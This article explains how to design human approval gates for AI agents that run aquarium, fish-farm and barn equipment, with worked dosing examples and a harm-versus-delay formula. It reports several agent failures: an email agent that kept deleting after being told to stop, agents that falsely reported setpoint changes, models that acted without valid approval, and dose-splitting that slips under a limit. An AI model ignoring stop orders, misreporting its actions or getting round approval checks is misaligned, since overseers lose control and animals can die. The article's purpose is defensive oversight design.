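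1. A camera above the tank films the fish, and software tracks their movements over five seconds.
2. The software combines distance, speed and acceleration into an activity score, which it uses to classify feeding as weak, medium or strong.
3. A language model receives the movement data, the water temperature and oxygen level, and feeding rules from experts. It writes out how much to feed, how often, what the feeder should do, and why.
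4. A conventional program checks this output and then sends the command to the feeder.

In the design, the model's command goes through the checking program to the feeder without needing a person's approval, although the researchers call the system decision support, a term that suggests a person decides. A fixed check can block an impossible amount or a badly formed command. But if the model mistakes weak feeding for strong and orders a normal-sized meal, the check may not catch the error.

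Liang and colleagues recorded ten days of feeding in a single tank of 78 young trout in Hangzhou, China. They trained the system on the first eight days and tested it on 30 clips from the last, ten for each feeding level. Without movement data, the model made the right feeding decision 33.33% of the time, the same as if it had given one answer for every clip. Adding movement data raised this to 93.33%, and further training raised it to 96.67%.

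These percentages correspond to 10, 28 and 29 correct clips out of 30, so the further training added one correct clip. Even if the clips were independent, 29 out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%. They were not really independent, because they showed the same fish in two feeding sessions on one day. With two meals a day and many decisions in each, even an error rate of a few percent would produce regular mistakes.

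The system also did not feed the fish during these recordings. The trout were fed at fixed times until they stopped eating, and staff removed the leftovers ten minutes later. The water stayed at 12 °C with more than 8 mg/L of oxygen, so the recordings include no real emergency in which the right decision was to withhold food. The model can usually identify how eagerly these trout are eating, but the results don't show how a month of its decisions would affect the fish or the water.

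An approval gate might be practical for feeding. Delaying a meal until a keeper answers is usually much less dangerous than delaying oxygen, and the gate could help prevent overfeeding, which pollutes the water. But the system can adjust feeding every few seconds, too often for anyone to approve each adjustment. A keeper could more easily approve the total for a meal and let the system decide how to spread it out.

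### Low risk for whom?

Heating and ventilation in buildings is the well-studied field most similar to climate control in a barn. Neubauer and colleagues sorted 66 studies of language models in this field into four levels, based on who is responsible for the final action. These levels also help describe agents that look after living things.

| Level of responsibility | In a building | With plants or animals |
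|---|---|---|
| The model advises and a person decides | The model recommends a change and an operator makes it | AQUA suggests a treatment and the farmer gives it |
| The model produces something and a person reviews it before use | An engineer checks a set of control parameters | A keeper approves a proposed dose |
| The model acts alone at low risk | The model changes an office temperature for comfort | An agent waters a vegetable bed |
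| The model acts alone at high risk | The model controls emergency ventilation | An agent controls the fans in a closed pig barn |

None of the 66 studies put a language model in the high-risk autonomous role. Four let one act alone at low risk, all in comfort or advisory settings. Neubauer and colleagues interpret this as consistent restraint by researchers. They want any model that goes beyond advice to have fixed constraints, a fallback controller and independent sensors to detect problems. They report that current prototypes lack these safeguards.

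The review covers only peer-reviewed work indexed in the Scopus database by the end of March 2026, and excludes preprints and product demonstrations. It would have excluded a project like DeVido's even if that project had involved a building. One person classified all the work, and the line between low and high risk is partly a matter of judgement. The finding is good evidence about what researchers publish in journals and conferences, but little evidence about what people have connected at home or on farms.

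The risk level also depends on who is inside. Changing a setpoint by two degrees affects comfort in an office, where people can open a window, put on a jumper or leave, but newly hatched chicks in a closed barn can do none of these. An office system moved into a barn would therefore go from the third level to the fourth, even with the same software and commands.

In the most advanced trial in the review, a language model chose the temperature settings in a real office. Energy savings were 47.9% over two test periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The people in the office told the system how they felt, which Neubauer and colleagues count as a safeguard. Pigs cannot report stale air, so a barn would need other measurements, such as carbon dioxide, ammonia and the animals' behaviour. Energy savings would also be a dangerous measure of success in a barn, because the easiest way to save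 energy on fans is to run them less.

Google has also opened its smart-home system to outside AI agents, including Claude, in an early version for developers. According to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*, an authorized agent can check and control compatible devices, but Google blocks it from unlocking doors, opening garages or disarming alarms. The owner gives permission when connecting the agent, which is different from approving each action.

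Those blocks protect the house from burglars. Suppose a keeper runs a lizard's heat lamp from a compatible smart plug and asks an agent to turn off everything unnecessary before a weekend away. Unless the keeper has labelled the plug clearly or set a rule for it, the agent may have no way to tell that lamp from the one in the hall.

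## How does an approval gate work, step by step?

Most agents that tend plants act without human approval. Suppose instead that a keeper puts an approval gate between an agent and the dosing pump on a 400-litre reef tank. Corals use up alkalinity as they grow, so the pump adds a little every day. According to the aquarium supplier Fauna Marin's guide, *Alkalinity, carbonate hardness*, corals react quickly to both too much and too little, by growing less or losing tissue. The guide recommends 6.5 to 8.5 dKH (degrees of carbonate hardness, the usual unit among reef keepers).

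The keeper's target is 8.5 dKH, and the tank is exactly there. But at 2:00 a.m. an automatic tester malfunctions and reports 6.0, so the agent calculates a correction of 2.5 dKH. According to UF/IFAS, 1 dKH equals 0.358 milliequivalents per litre, a measure of how much acid the water can neutralize. The solution in the pump's container has 1.9 milliequivalents (meq) per millilitre:

400 L × 0.358 meq/L = 143 meq to raise the tank by 1 dKH

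2.5 × 143 meq = 358 meq

358 meq ÷ 1.9 meq/mL = 188 mL

The arithmetic is correct, but the dose would take the tank to 11.0 dKH. With a gate in place, the proposal goes through nine steps:

1. The agent submits the exact action: run pump 2 for 47 minutes to add 188 mL.
2. A rule decides whether the action needs approval. On this tank, any dose above 40 mL does.
3. The gate saves the command and holds it, and the pump stays off.
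4. The request appears on the keeper's phone.
5. If the keeper accepts, the gate issues a permit for that pump, amount and duration.
6. Just before the command runs, the gate checks the permit and the state of the tank again.
7. The pump's controller runs the command.
8. The gate reads back how much the pump delivered and how the water changed.
9. The gate stores a record of the proposal, the decision and the result.

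Software for agents already offers most of these steps, but its makers designed it mainly for payments, files and messages.

### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting messages. A screenshot that Willison (2026) described shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

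Yue is director of alignment at Meta, so she knew more about agents than most users do. She said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. This is her own diagnosis and may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and wondered whether she had missed one.

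Under either explanation, nothing outside the model's own text could block the delete command. A gate in the software would have held the first deletion whether or not the model still had the instruction. The summaries that let an agent run for months could drop "ask before dosing" in the same way. Yue's messages also failed to stop the agent because they went through the agent itself, so a tank needs a switch that cuts the pump's power directly.

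Builders can put the gate in three places:

| Where the gate sits | What it can hold | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Tool calls that the agent makes through that software | A script the agent writes that contacts the pump directly |
| The tool server, or a proxy in front of it | Every call to that server, from any agent | The pump's phone app, or another network route to the pump |
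| The device controller | Every electronic command to the pump | The manual button, or a pump that sticks on |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. The proxy uses a language model to classify tools by consequence, such as deleting, spending money or controlling something physical. It then forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user. If the classification fails or has low confidence, the proxy asks the user.

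This design has a serious gap for dosing because the classifier reads the tool's name and description but not the details of each call. It would treat 10 mL and a full litre alike, so a gate on a pump has to read the amount.

The controller is the best place to enforce the decision because it covers the most routes to the pump. However, it has no record of last week's tests, so it is a poor place to make the decision. The agent's software can therefore prepare the request, while the controller blocks any large dose without a valid permit. If a cheap pump cannot check permits, the keeper can store the pump's password in the proxy so the agent never has it.

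### What the keeper sees

A bare prompt might read:

> The agent wants to use doser_2. Allow?

The keeper can answer this only by deciding whether to trust the agent. A more useful prompt would give the keeper something to check:

> Add 188 mL of alkalinity solution to the reef tank from pump 2, over 47 minutes?
>
> Reason: one test at 2:00 read 6.0 dKH. Target: 8.5.
>
> Last three daily tests: 8.5, 8.6, 8.5. Normal use: about 0.4 dKH a day.
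>
> Solution added in the past 24 hours: 30 mL, as usual.
>
> Expected result: 8.5 dKH. If the 2:00 test is wrong and the tank is still at 8.5, the result will be 11.0.
>
> If you do not answer by 4:00, the pump will not give this dose. Normal daily dosing will continue.
>
> Approve / Change amount / Test again / Reject

The history makes the mistake much easier to notice. A drop of 2.5 dKH in a day is about six times this tank's normal daily use. Reef Exclusive, an aquarium retailer, puts typical use at 0.2 to 0.5 dKH a day in a lightly stocked tank and 1.5 to 2 or more in one packed with fast-growing stony corals. Even if the daily dosing had failed completely, this tank's alkalinity should have fallen only to about 8.1 dKH. The most likely explanation is a bad test, so "Test again" is the right button.

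The keeper can check with a handheld meter in a few minutes, but that test can also go wrong. The UF/IFAS instructions for one such meter require exactly 1 mL of reagent in a 10 mL sample and note that spilled reagent can keep the colour from developing fully. If the hand test also reads 6.0, a second one is worth doing before adding the 188 mL.

Even if the 6.0 reading were correct, the proposed dose would raise alkalinity too quickly. Bulk Reef Supply, another retailer, recommends spreading any correction above 1.4 dKH over several days and testing in between, which here would mean 94 mL on each of two days. If the tank were really at 8.5, the first dose would raise it to 9.75, and a correct test the next day would reveal the error before the second dose. Experiments on prompts can measure how often people use such details.

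The gate should fill in the prompt's details from its own data wherever possible. If the agent writes the whole message, it can describe a dose of 18 mL when the held command contains 188 mL. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* recommends showing users exactly what an action will do, including all its arguments.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems with runtime approval and finds that most request approval for one command or call at a time. Some, including the agent framework LangChain, let the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Editing is useful for doses, but it can introduce errors. A tired keeper who means to change 188 to 94 could type 940, so the gate should check an edited dose against the same limits as any other.

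### One approval, one dose

The pump must deliver what the keeper approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one way to ensure this. When a call needs approval, the software saves a snapshot of the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment. After approval, it resumes from the snapshot, so an approved 188 mL cannot become 198 mL. The agent can do other work while it waits for approval.

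Commercial products have failed at this step. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product then did. In one of these cases, the reviewer saw a command without some of its arguments, and in another, the product carried out an approved action on the wrong machine. In the other five advisories, the approval remained valid after something important had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

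Both kinds of mistake could happen at a tank. An approval for pump 2 might start pump 3, or somebody might refill the container with a solution twice as strong after the keeper approves 188 mL. Santos-Grueiro chose the advisories because they described such failures, so they don't show how often approvals go wrong.

An approval should also work only once. In *Agenra* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each permit covers one operation with exact arguments, and the software marks the permit as used before it calls the tool. Suppose the pump delivers 188 mL but the Wi-Fi drops before the confirmation reaches the agent, which assumes the dose failed and tries again. If the software waited for confirmation before marking the permit as used, the second dose would go through. The tank would get 376 mL in total, and its alkalinity would rise from 8.5 to 13.5 dKH. Because the software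 marks the permit first, the second attempt needs a new approval.

The disadvantage is that a command lost on its way to the pump also uses up its permit, and the tank gets nothing. For a correction that can wait a day, a missed dose is much better than a double one. But missing a command such as "switch on the aerator" is worse than sending it twice, because repeating it does no harm. "Set the heater to 26 °C" is also safe to repeat, but "raise the heater by 1 °C" is not. A designer can make many duplicates harmless by choosing commands that name the final state. A dose command can't be written this way, but it can carry a serial number so that the controller won't run it twice.

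Some software restarts a task after approval, which is another way actions can be duplicated. In one of Cloudflare's designs, code written by the model runs again from the beginning, and the system reads the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them. This works only if the log is complete. If the computer crashes after the pump has run but before the log records it, the restarted task could dose the tank again.

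A connection can also fail during the dose. If the gate sends "start" and is due to send "stop" 47 minutes later, a connection that drops in between leaves the pump running, with much the same result as the stuck pumps that emptied their containers into reef tanks. The controller should instead receive the amount and duration in one command and stop the pump itself.

### Six hours late

Suppose the keeper's phone is on silent, and the keeper approves the request at 8:10, six hours after the agent sent it. The alkalinity that the corals normally use in that time matters little. Even if the gate had paused all dosing overnight, this tank would have lost only about 0.1 dKH, and a densely stocked one using 2 dKH a day would have lost 0.5. The result depends much more on whether the test was right and what other people did during the delay.

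| Tank at 2:10 | What happened by 8:10 | Tank after the late dose |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 dKH (test correct) | Nothing | 8.5 dKH |
| 6.0 dKH (test correct) | Somebody added 188 mL by hand | 11.0 dKH |
| 8.5 dKH (test wrong) | Nothing | 11.0 dKH |
| 8.5 dKH (test wrong) | Somebody added 188 mL by hand | 13.5 dKH |

The delay also means the gate can catch the error. Suppose the gate releases the dose only if a new test reads below 6.5. If the tester is working again at 8:00, it will show 8.5 or more in three of these four cases, and the gate will block the dose. If the tester still reports 6.0, the check will pass and the dose will go in.

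Widely used software often omits the second check. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval feature nor the coding-agent toolkit OpenHands rereads the outside state when an approved action runs. In a test with LangChain, the facts behind an approval changed after the agent requested it, and the unmodified software still carried out all 28 affected actions. In matching runs, an added check at execution blocked all 28. A smarter model could not have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the action.

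Models often fail to check approvals even when they can. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, five models handled office-style tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Something then changed without notice. Four of the models went ahead without valid approval in 25 to 34 of 36 runs, and the fifth did so in 17 of the 22 runs it answered. When the software notified them of the change, the three strongest models almost always held back. The tasks involved tickets and files, but the findings should also apply to pumps because they concern when software checks an approval. The check added less than a millisecond on average, which is negligible compared with the time spent waiting for a keeper to wake up.

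An approval should also expire. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They kept each proposed action fixed and judged it again eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the initially correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the system. An automatic checker gave the approvals and the simulations included no living organisms, so these rates can't be used to estimate how quickly approvals go out of date for tanks.

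Their remedy is easier to transfer. It estimates how long an approval will stay valid:

time valid = distance from the limit ÷ recent speed of change

Suppose a 188 mL dose is acceptable as long as the tank starts below 6.5 dKH. A reading of 6.0 is 0.5 dKH below that limit, so if alkalinity has been changing by 0.4 dKH a day, the approval should last about 30 hours. In the densely stocked tank that lost its oxygen supply, an approval based on a reading of 6 mg/L would last only 8 minutes. With this rule, the share of approvals that went out of date fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues also compared performance, the rule did not reduce it, while a fixed deadline made it noticeably worse.

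But the rule would let the late dose through, because six hours is well short of 30. It assumes that the first reading was right and that the tank keeps changing at about its recent speed. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can outpace the estimate, and a person pouring in a jug of buffer causes a very abrupt change. For this tank, a simple two-hour limit plus a new test is safer, and wrongly refusing a dose does little harm. In either case, the clock should start when the tester takes the reading, because an approval given at 8:10 is still based on water sampled at 2:00.

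### When nobody answers

The *timeout default* is what the system does if nobody responds in time. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim waits up to seven days. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. These delays are reasonable for an expense claim but far too slow for a tank that is losing oxygen.

If no one answers the request for the 188 mL dose, the default should be not to give it. The request expires at 4:00, the normal 30 mL a day continues, and the agent submits a new request with a new test in the morning. If the gate stopped all dosing instead, alkalinity would slowly fall whenever a request went unanswered.

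Shraga and colleagues stress that doing nothing is not always safe. A spare aerator, for example, should start without waiting for an answer. The keeper should therefore choose a timeout default for each device before the first emergency.

Lost connections can delay approvals. Cloudflare recommends storing pending approvals so that they survive a disconnection. This is helpful for an expense claim, but at a tank it means that an approval tapped at 2:30 on a phone without signal might reach the pump at 9:00, when the phone reconnects. The command should therefore include its expiry time, and the controller should check that time against its own clock. If the controller has lost the time after a power cut, it should refuse the dose.

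### Small doses and standing permissions

The rule on this tank requires approval for any dose above 40 mL. An agent could still add 190 mL without approval by giving five doses of 38 mL. It could do this without intending to evade the rule. If the tester is stuck at 6.0, an agent that makes a small correction after every test will keep correcting, and at 38 mL every half hour, it will give the fifth dose two hours after the first.

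The gate must check the total given over a period as well as the size of each dose. If it allows 40 mL in any 24 hours, a second 38 mL dose within that time needs approval.

Splitting a dose can also be good practice, as with the two doses of 94 mL. The keeper could approve both in advance, but the first dose changes the conditions for the second. Santos-Grueiro saw the same problem in software. All five models submitted two changes together, both approved for the same version of a record. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the second approval, but the unprotected software applied both changes every time. The keeper's approval should therefore make the second dose conditional, for example on a test the next day reading between 7.0 and 7.5 dKH.

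*Standing permissions* are approvals that cover future actions. A keeper who has approved the same 30 mL every morning for a month will want an "always allow" button, and for routine doses that is sensible. The danger is that the permission covers more than the keeper had in mind. "Always allow pump 2" covers 30 mL and 3 litres. Santos-Grueiro accepts standing rules only if the software checks each action in full against a recorded scope. For this tank, the scope could be:

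- pump 2, up to 40 mL in any 24 hours;
- only while the last two tests are between 7.5 and 8.5 dKH;
- only with the current strength of solution;
- for the next 30 days.

People may use standing rules less than designers expect. Yan let one group of participants set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, before they supervised an agent through a simulated day. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in that group, participants had approved 133 one by one, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. But the simulated day had only 18 actions, and a keeper who has approved a hundred identical doses has a much stronger reason to choose "allow".

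### Did anything actually happen?

After the command runs, the agent may report that the dose is complete. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) shows why a keeper should not rely on that report. In the study, language-model agents changed setpoints in a real air-handling plant in South Korea, of the kind that keeps industrial rooms very dry. An independent safety layer checked every command against fixed limits, wrote the value to the plant, read it back and logged it, without a person approving each change. The agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target range in 12 of 14 live runs.

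But in at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. In one run, it reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without sending a command, and it gave read-back values for four of them. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. Joo and Kim could detect the false reports because the safety layer kept its own log. A person who read only the agent's messages would have thought it was adjusting the temperature.

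In runs with GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the agent's factual claims had no support in the data available at that point, compared with 4% to 19% in runs with gpt-5.6-sol. In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, the software added current readings to every prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using a tool. In those two runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures. The percentages come from a few runs in one plant with no animals, so they may not apply elsewhere. But even one false report could kill a tank of fish, because a keeper who approves a spare aerator and is told it is running will probably go back to sleep.

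*Read-back* means checking the device and the environment after a command, without relying on the agent's account. For the reef tank, the controller confirms that it accepted the command, a scale under the container shows how much solution left it, and a later test shows whether the water changed. Checking the environment takes longest. A setpoint that reads back correctly after one second shows only that the controller has stored the number. In the climate-control plant, humidity took 15 to 21 minutes to reach its target range after the first accepted command, and temperature took about an hour in the four runs where it reached its range.

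Testing the water with the faulty tester can mislead in two ways. If it always reads 2.5 dKH too low, it will show 8.5 after the dose, as the agent predicted, while the tank is really at 11.0. If it is stuck at 6.0, the dose will seem to have had no effect, and the agent may propose another 188 mL, which would take the tank to 13.5. When a dose leaves the container but the reading doesn't change, the gate should treat that as a fault and block further corrections until the keeper has tested the water by hand.

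The gate must also keep a record. Cloudflare's sample stores the decision, who made it, when and why, along with a reference to the task. A tank's record should also include the exact dose, the reading it was based on, the time of that reading and the read-back. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the record of what happened, not the agent's account. The gate can also attach the keeper's reason for rejecting a dose to the next request, in case the agent's summary omits it.

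## Which actions should wait for a person, and which should not?

An action should wait for a person if the harm a reviewer is likely to prevent is greater than the harm and trouble that asking causes. So on the reef tank, the agent waits for the keeper's approval before giving a dose above 40 mL, but starts a spare aerator without asking.

### Deriving the rule

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses a similar comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults. It combines how often each one misses a fault or raises a false alarm with how much harm those errors do and how likely a fault is. A rule for approval gates needs seven quantities. The values below are illustrative, on a scale where 100 is the loss of every fish in the tank.

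| Symbol | Meaning | Large chemical dose | Emergency aeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposal is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H | Harm if a wrong proposal runs | 100 | 1 |
| d | Catch rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f | False-rejection rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L | Harm from delaying a right action | 0.1 | 60 |
| R | Harm from refusing a right action | 0.5 | 100 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's attention | 0.05 | 0.05 |

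Without a gate, only wrong proposals do harm, and the average harm per proposal is p·H.

With a gate, the reviewer misses some wrong proposals, which adds p·(1 − d)·H. Right proposals now cause harm too, because the reviewer accepts most of them late and refuses the rest. That adds (1 − p)·[(1 − f)·L + f·R]. Each request also costs c. The gate helps if this total is less than p·H, which simplifies to:

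p·d·H > (1 − p)·[(1 − f)·L + f·R] + c

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the price of asking.

For the large dose, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5. The right side is 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) + 0.05, or about 0.18. The gate prevents about 14 times as much harm as it causes, so the dose should wait for a person.

Emergency aeration should start at once. The left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025, because running an aerator unnecessarily does little harm. The right side is 0.95 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.05, or about 61, because many fish would die while the keeper wakes up.

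Neither answer depends much on the exact numbers. With the other values unchanged, the gate on the dose is worthwhile if more than about 0.4% of proposals are wrong, or if the reviewer catches more than about 4% of the wrong ones. The gate on the aerator would do more harm than good even if 99% of the agent's emergencies were false alarms.

The burden on the reviewer's attention usually decides whether routine doses should wait for approval. Suppose 1% of the agent's 30 mL doses are wrong and each wrong one does 1 unit of harm. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 0.005 units of harm per request, but the attention each request takes is equivalent to 0.05 units of harm, ten times as much.

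### Common rules leave out the harm of waiting

Most published advice on approval gates concerns software, where waiting usually does little damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule: an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over budget.

This rule can fail badly in a tank. An agent that is only 60% sure its oxygen probe is right might have to ask before starting an aerator. It would also have to ask before releasing oxygen from an emergency cylinder, because the release can't be undone.

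*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the actions on one list, allows those on another, and sends everything else to a person. A builder can put turning on the aerator on the allowed list, but an emergency measure that nobody thought to list, such as opening a barn's side curtains, would have to wait for approval.

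*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, compares how soon an action must happen with how long a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for review, the machine may act only within an *action envelope*, a set of limits that an accountable person has approved in advance.

The framework, a conceptual proposal with no experiment, treats reversibility as the most important criterion. According to the proposal, physical systems would need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone. For animals, the effects of inaction can also be irreversible, so the rule has to compare the outcomes of acting and not acting.

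Neubauer and colleagues put emergency ventilation without human oversight in their highest risk category. This seems to conflict with letting an agent start an aerator, but much of the risk comes from an agent that can also turn the ventilation off or fails to turn it on. A builder can let the agent start the equipment but not stop it, and add a simple controller that starts it if the agent doesn't.

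### Run protective actions at once, but gate their reversal

Suppose oxygen drops at 1:20 a.m. and the agent starts the spare aerator. By 1:40 the reading is normal, and the agent proposes switching the spare off. Switching it off could kill every fish if the main pump is still broken or the probe is wrong, so H is 100. Leaving it on until morning uses only a little electricity, so L might be 0.01 and R 0.02. With the other values unchanged, the gate prevents 2.5 units of harm and causes about 0.06.

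The agent should therefore start the spare aerator immediately, tell the keeper, and wait for approval before switching it off. The keeper needs to be told because the original fault is still there. For example, if the spare runs on a six-hour battery, the keeper needs to know that at 1:20 rather than in the morning.

Rules for industrial machines also treat starting and stopping differently, but usually the other way round. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, stop controls take priority over start controls, and releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Restarting generally requires a deliberate human action, although automatic machines may restart themselves if this creates no hazard. Similarly, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI systems, lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process as an example of an action that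 needs approval.

These rules suit machines that are usually safest when off, such as a press or a saw. If a fish farm copied them, its agent would have to ask before restarting a tripped air pump, even though an air pump is usually safest when running.

### Size, rate and running total

A gate for dosing needs a size limit as well as a direction, and the formula can help set that limit. If the burden of asking is 0.18 units, p is 0.05 and d is 0.5, the gate is worthwhile when a wrong dose would do more than about 7 units of harm.

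Suppose a mistaken 400 mL dose would kill every fish. If harm grows in proportion to the dose, the limit should be about 29 mL. If harm grows with the square of the dose, so that small mistakes do very little, the limit should be about 108 mL. The keeper's 40 mL limit is between these figures, and staying near the lower one is sensible until somebody knows how the animals respond.

Many products can't apply such a limit without extra programming. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that several systems, including LangChain's approval feature and ChatGPT Actions, require approval based on the tool being used, not the exact command, much as Yan's proxy does.

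A limit on each action also misses small changes that add up too quickly. An agent that raises the temperature setpoint by 0.5 °C eight times in an hour has raised it by 4 °C, and the Merck Veterinary Manual lists temperature fluctuation as a hazard that can weaken fishes' immune systems. The gate should therefore limit the total change per hour and per day as well.

The right period for a chemical's running total depends on how long the chemical stays in the water. The Merck manual associates copper above 0.2 mg/L with sudden, catastrophic deaths. If an agent adds 0.05 mg/L every Sunday to treat parasites, and none of the copper leaves the water, the fifth dose brings the tank to 0.25 mg/L, but a daily or weekly limit would allow every dose. The gate should instead estimate how much copper is still in the tank. If the keeper changes a quarter of the water after the fourth dose, the estimate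 falls from 0.20 to 0.15 mg/L.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more general reason to review some small actions. It assumes that mistakes do more harm when they build on earlier unreviewed actions. In one example, the basic harm from an unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the best policy is still to review about a fifth of the actions. If mistakes did not build on one another, the best policy would be to review none.

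The model does not include the harm of waiting, and its numbers are only examples. But routine dosing has the same problem, because each dose changes the water the next dose enters. The keeper could let the 30 mL doses run without approving each one, and review the total dosed and the water tests once a week.

### Limits, alarms and calibration

Changing a limit, an alarm or a probe's calibration can make many later decisions wrong, even though it does not directly affect the water. If an agent recalibrates a pH probe so that it reads 0.5 too low, the agent will propose too much buffer every time. H therefore includes the harm from all those later doses, while delaying the recalibration until morning usually does very little harm.

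*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets only people change an action envelope or disable a control. The EU regulation goes further and forbids any change to a safety function's settings that could create a hazard, whether the machine or its operator makes it. For an animal system, that would mean the agent could not change some limits even with approval.

An alarm with the wrong threshold can be useless. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, describes a series of mouse deaths at the University of Notre Dame, including three in a flooded cage. The university had alarms for water-flow problems, but they did not alert veterinary staff in the initial cases. The attending veterinarian asked for a lower threshold only after mice had died. An agent told to reduce nuisance alerts could create the same problem by raising a threshold, and staff might not notice until the next flood.

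An agent's request to change an alarm should go to whoever is responsible for that alarm. At UC Davis, a scientist and a technician in charge of each animal facility must make sure that the required alarms work, test them at least once a year and set up a list of people to call. Changes to that list should also need approval, because an alarm that calls a former employee may go unanswered.

Making an alarm more sensitive is usually safe without approval. If the agent raises the low-oxygen alarm threshold from 6 to 7 mg/L, the keeper gets more time to respond. But after too many false alarms, the keeper could start ignoring real ones, so the agent should still report the change.

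### Approving a plan before the night begins

If the keeper sleeps through a request and the timeout default is to do nothing, the gate blocks every proposal, right or wrong. In the formula, d and f both become 1 and c is close to zero, which leaves p·H to compare with (1 − p)·R. For the large dose, these are 5 and 0.475, so blocking it is still better than letting it run. For the aerator, they are 0.05 and 95, so blocking it is much worse.

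At night, therefore, the practical choice is often between letting the agent act and forbidding it to act. The keeper can make that choice in the evening by approving an action envelope. For the reef tank, it might be:

- If either oxygen probe reads below 6 mg/L, start the spare aerator and leave it on.
- Give the usual 30 mL of alkalinity solution if the last two tests were between 8.0 and 8.7 dKH.
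- Do not feed the fish, change any setpoint or give any other dose.
- Call the keeper if oxygen is still below 6 mg/L five minutes after the aerator starts, or if the water is colder than 24 °C or warmer than 27 °C.
- At 8:00 a.m., stop routine dosing until the keeper approves a new plan. The aerator rule never expires.

Unlike asking during the night, this lets the keeper decide while awake and able to test the water and look at the fish. One careful decision replaces several hurried ones, and urgent actions don't have to wait. As with any approval, software outside the agent must enforce the plan.

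Some evidence suggests that people review plans more critically than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they catch dangerous mistakes more often.

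A plan can also omit a problem, such as a leaking pipe, and then the agent can only call for help. A software system may be able to wait until morning for someone to approve an unforeseen action, but animals may not, so the plan needs an alarm loud enough to wake somebody and a person close enough to come. If neither exists, the keeper should approve a wider range of protective actions in advance or keep fewer animals in the tank.

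### When the safe direction is wrong

The advice so far assumes that each device has one direction that is usually safe. This is a useful starting point, but every device has exceptions.

| Device | Usually safe without asking | Should usually wait | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pump | Switching on | Switching off | The pump is forcing too much gas into the water |
| Dosing pump | Switching off | A large dose | The pump removes chlorine or supplies a needed drug |
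| Heater | Switching off when the water is too warm | Raising the setpoint | The thermometer is wrong and the water is cold |
| Barn fans | Speeding up | Slowing down | Newly hatched chicks could chill on a cold night |

*Stopping a pump can limit an overdose, but it can also cut off the fish's oxygen.* Many tanks have a separate filter chamber, where a dosing pump adds chemicals and a larger pump returns the water to the fish. If the dosing pump sticks on, stopping the return pump keeps the rest of the overdose away from the fish. But the return pump may also supply most of their oxygen, and without it, fish in a densely stocked tank might survive only about 20 minutes. The agent should stop the dosing pump first, and stop the return pump only if something else is aerating the tank.

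Stopping the dosing pump can also be dangerous. Some systems use this pump to add a dechlorinator to incoming tap water. If the agent stops it because it suspects an overdose, chlorinated water will keep flowing in, and the Merck manual lists any detectable chlorine as a hazard. The agent must also close the water inlet.

Robotics has a similar problem, because cutting the power to a humanoid robot can make it fall. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore used a controller that brings the robot to a stable standing position. They simulated stops from many points in the robot's movements and trained a model to predict when a stop would succeed. For self-driving cars, *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions the assumption that less movement always means less risk. Under the EU regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional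 risks, and a machine needs one only if the stop would reduce the danger.

A keeper can run a simpler version of the robot test. During the day, with somebody watching, the keeper switches off the return pump and measures how quickly oxygen falls with only the air stone running. If the oxygen level stays above 6 mg/L for an hour, the agent can safely stop the return pump for a few minutes. The keeper should repeat the test as the fish grow.

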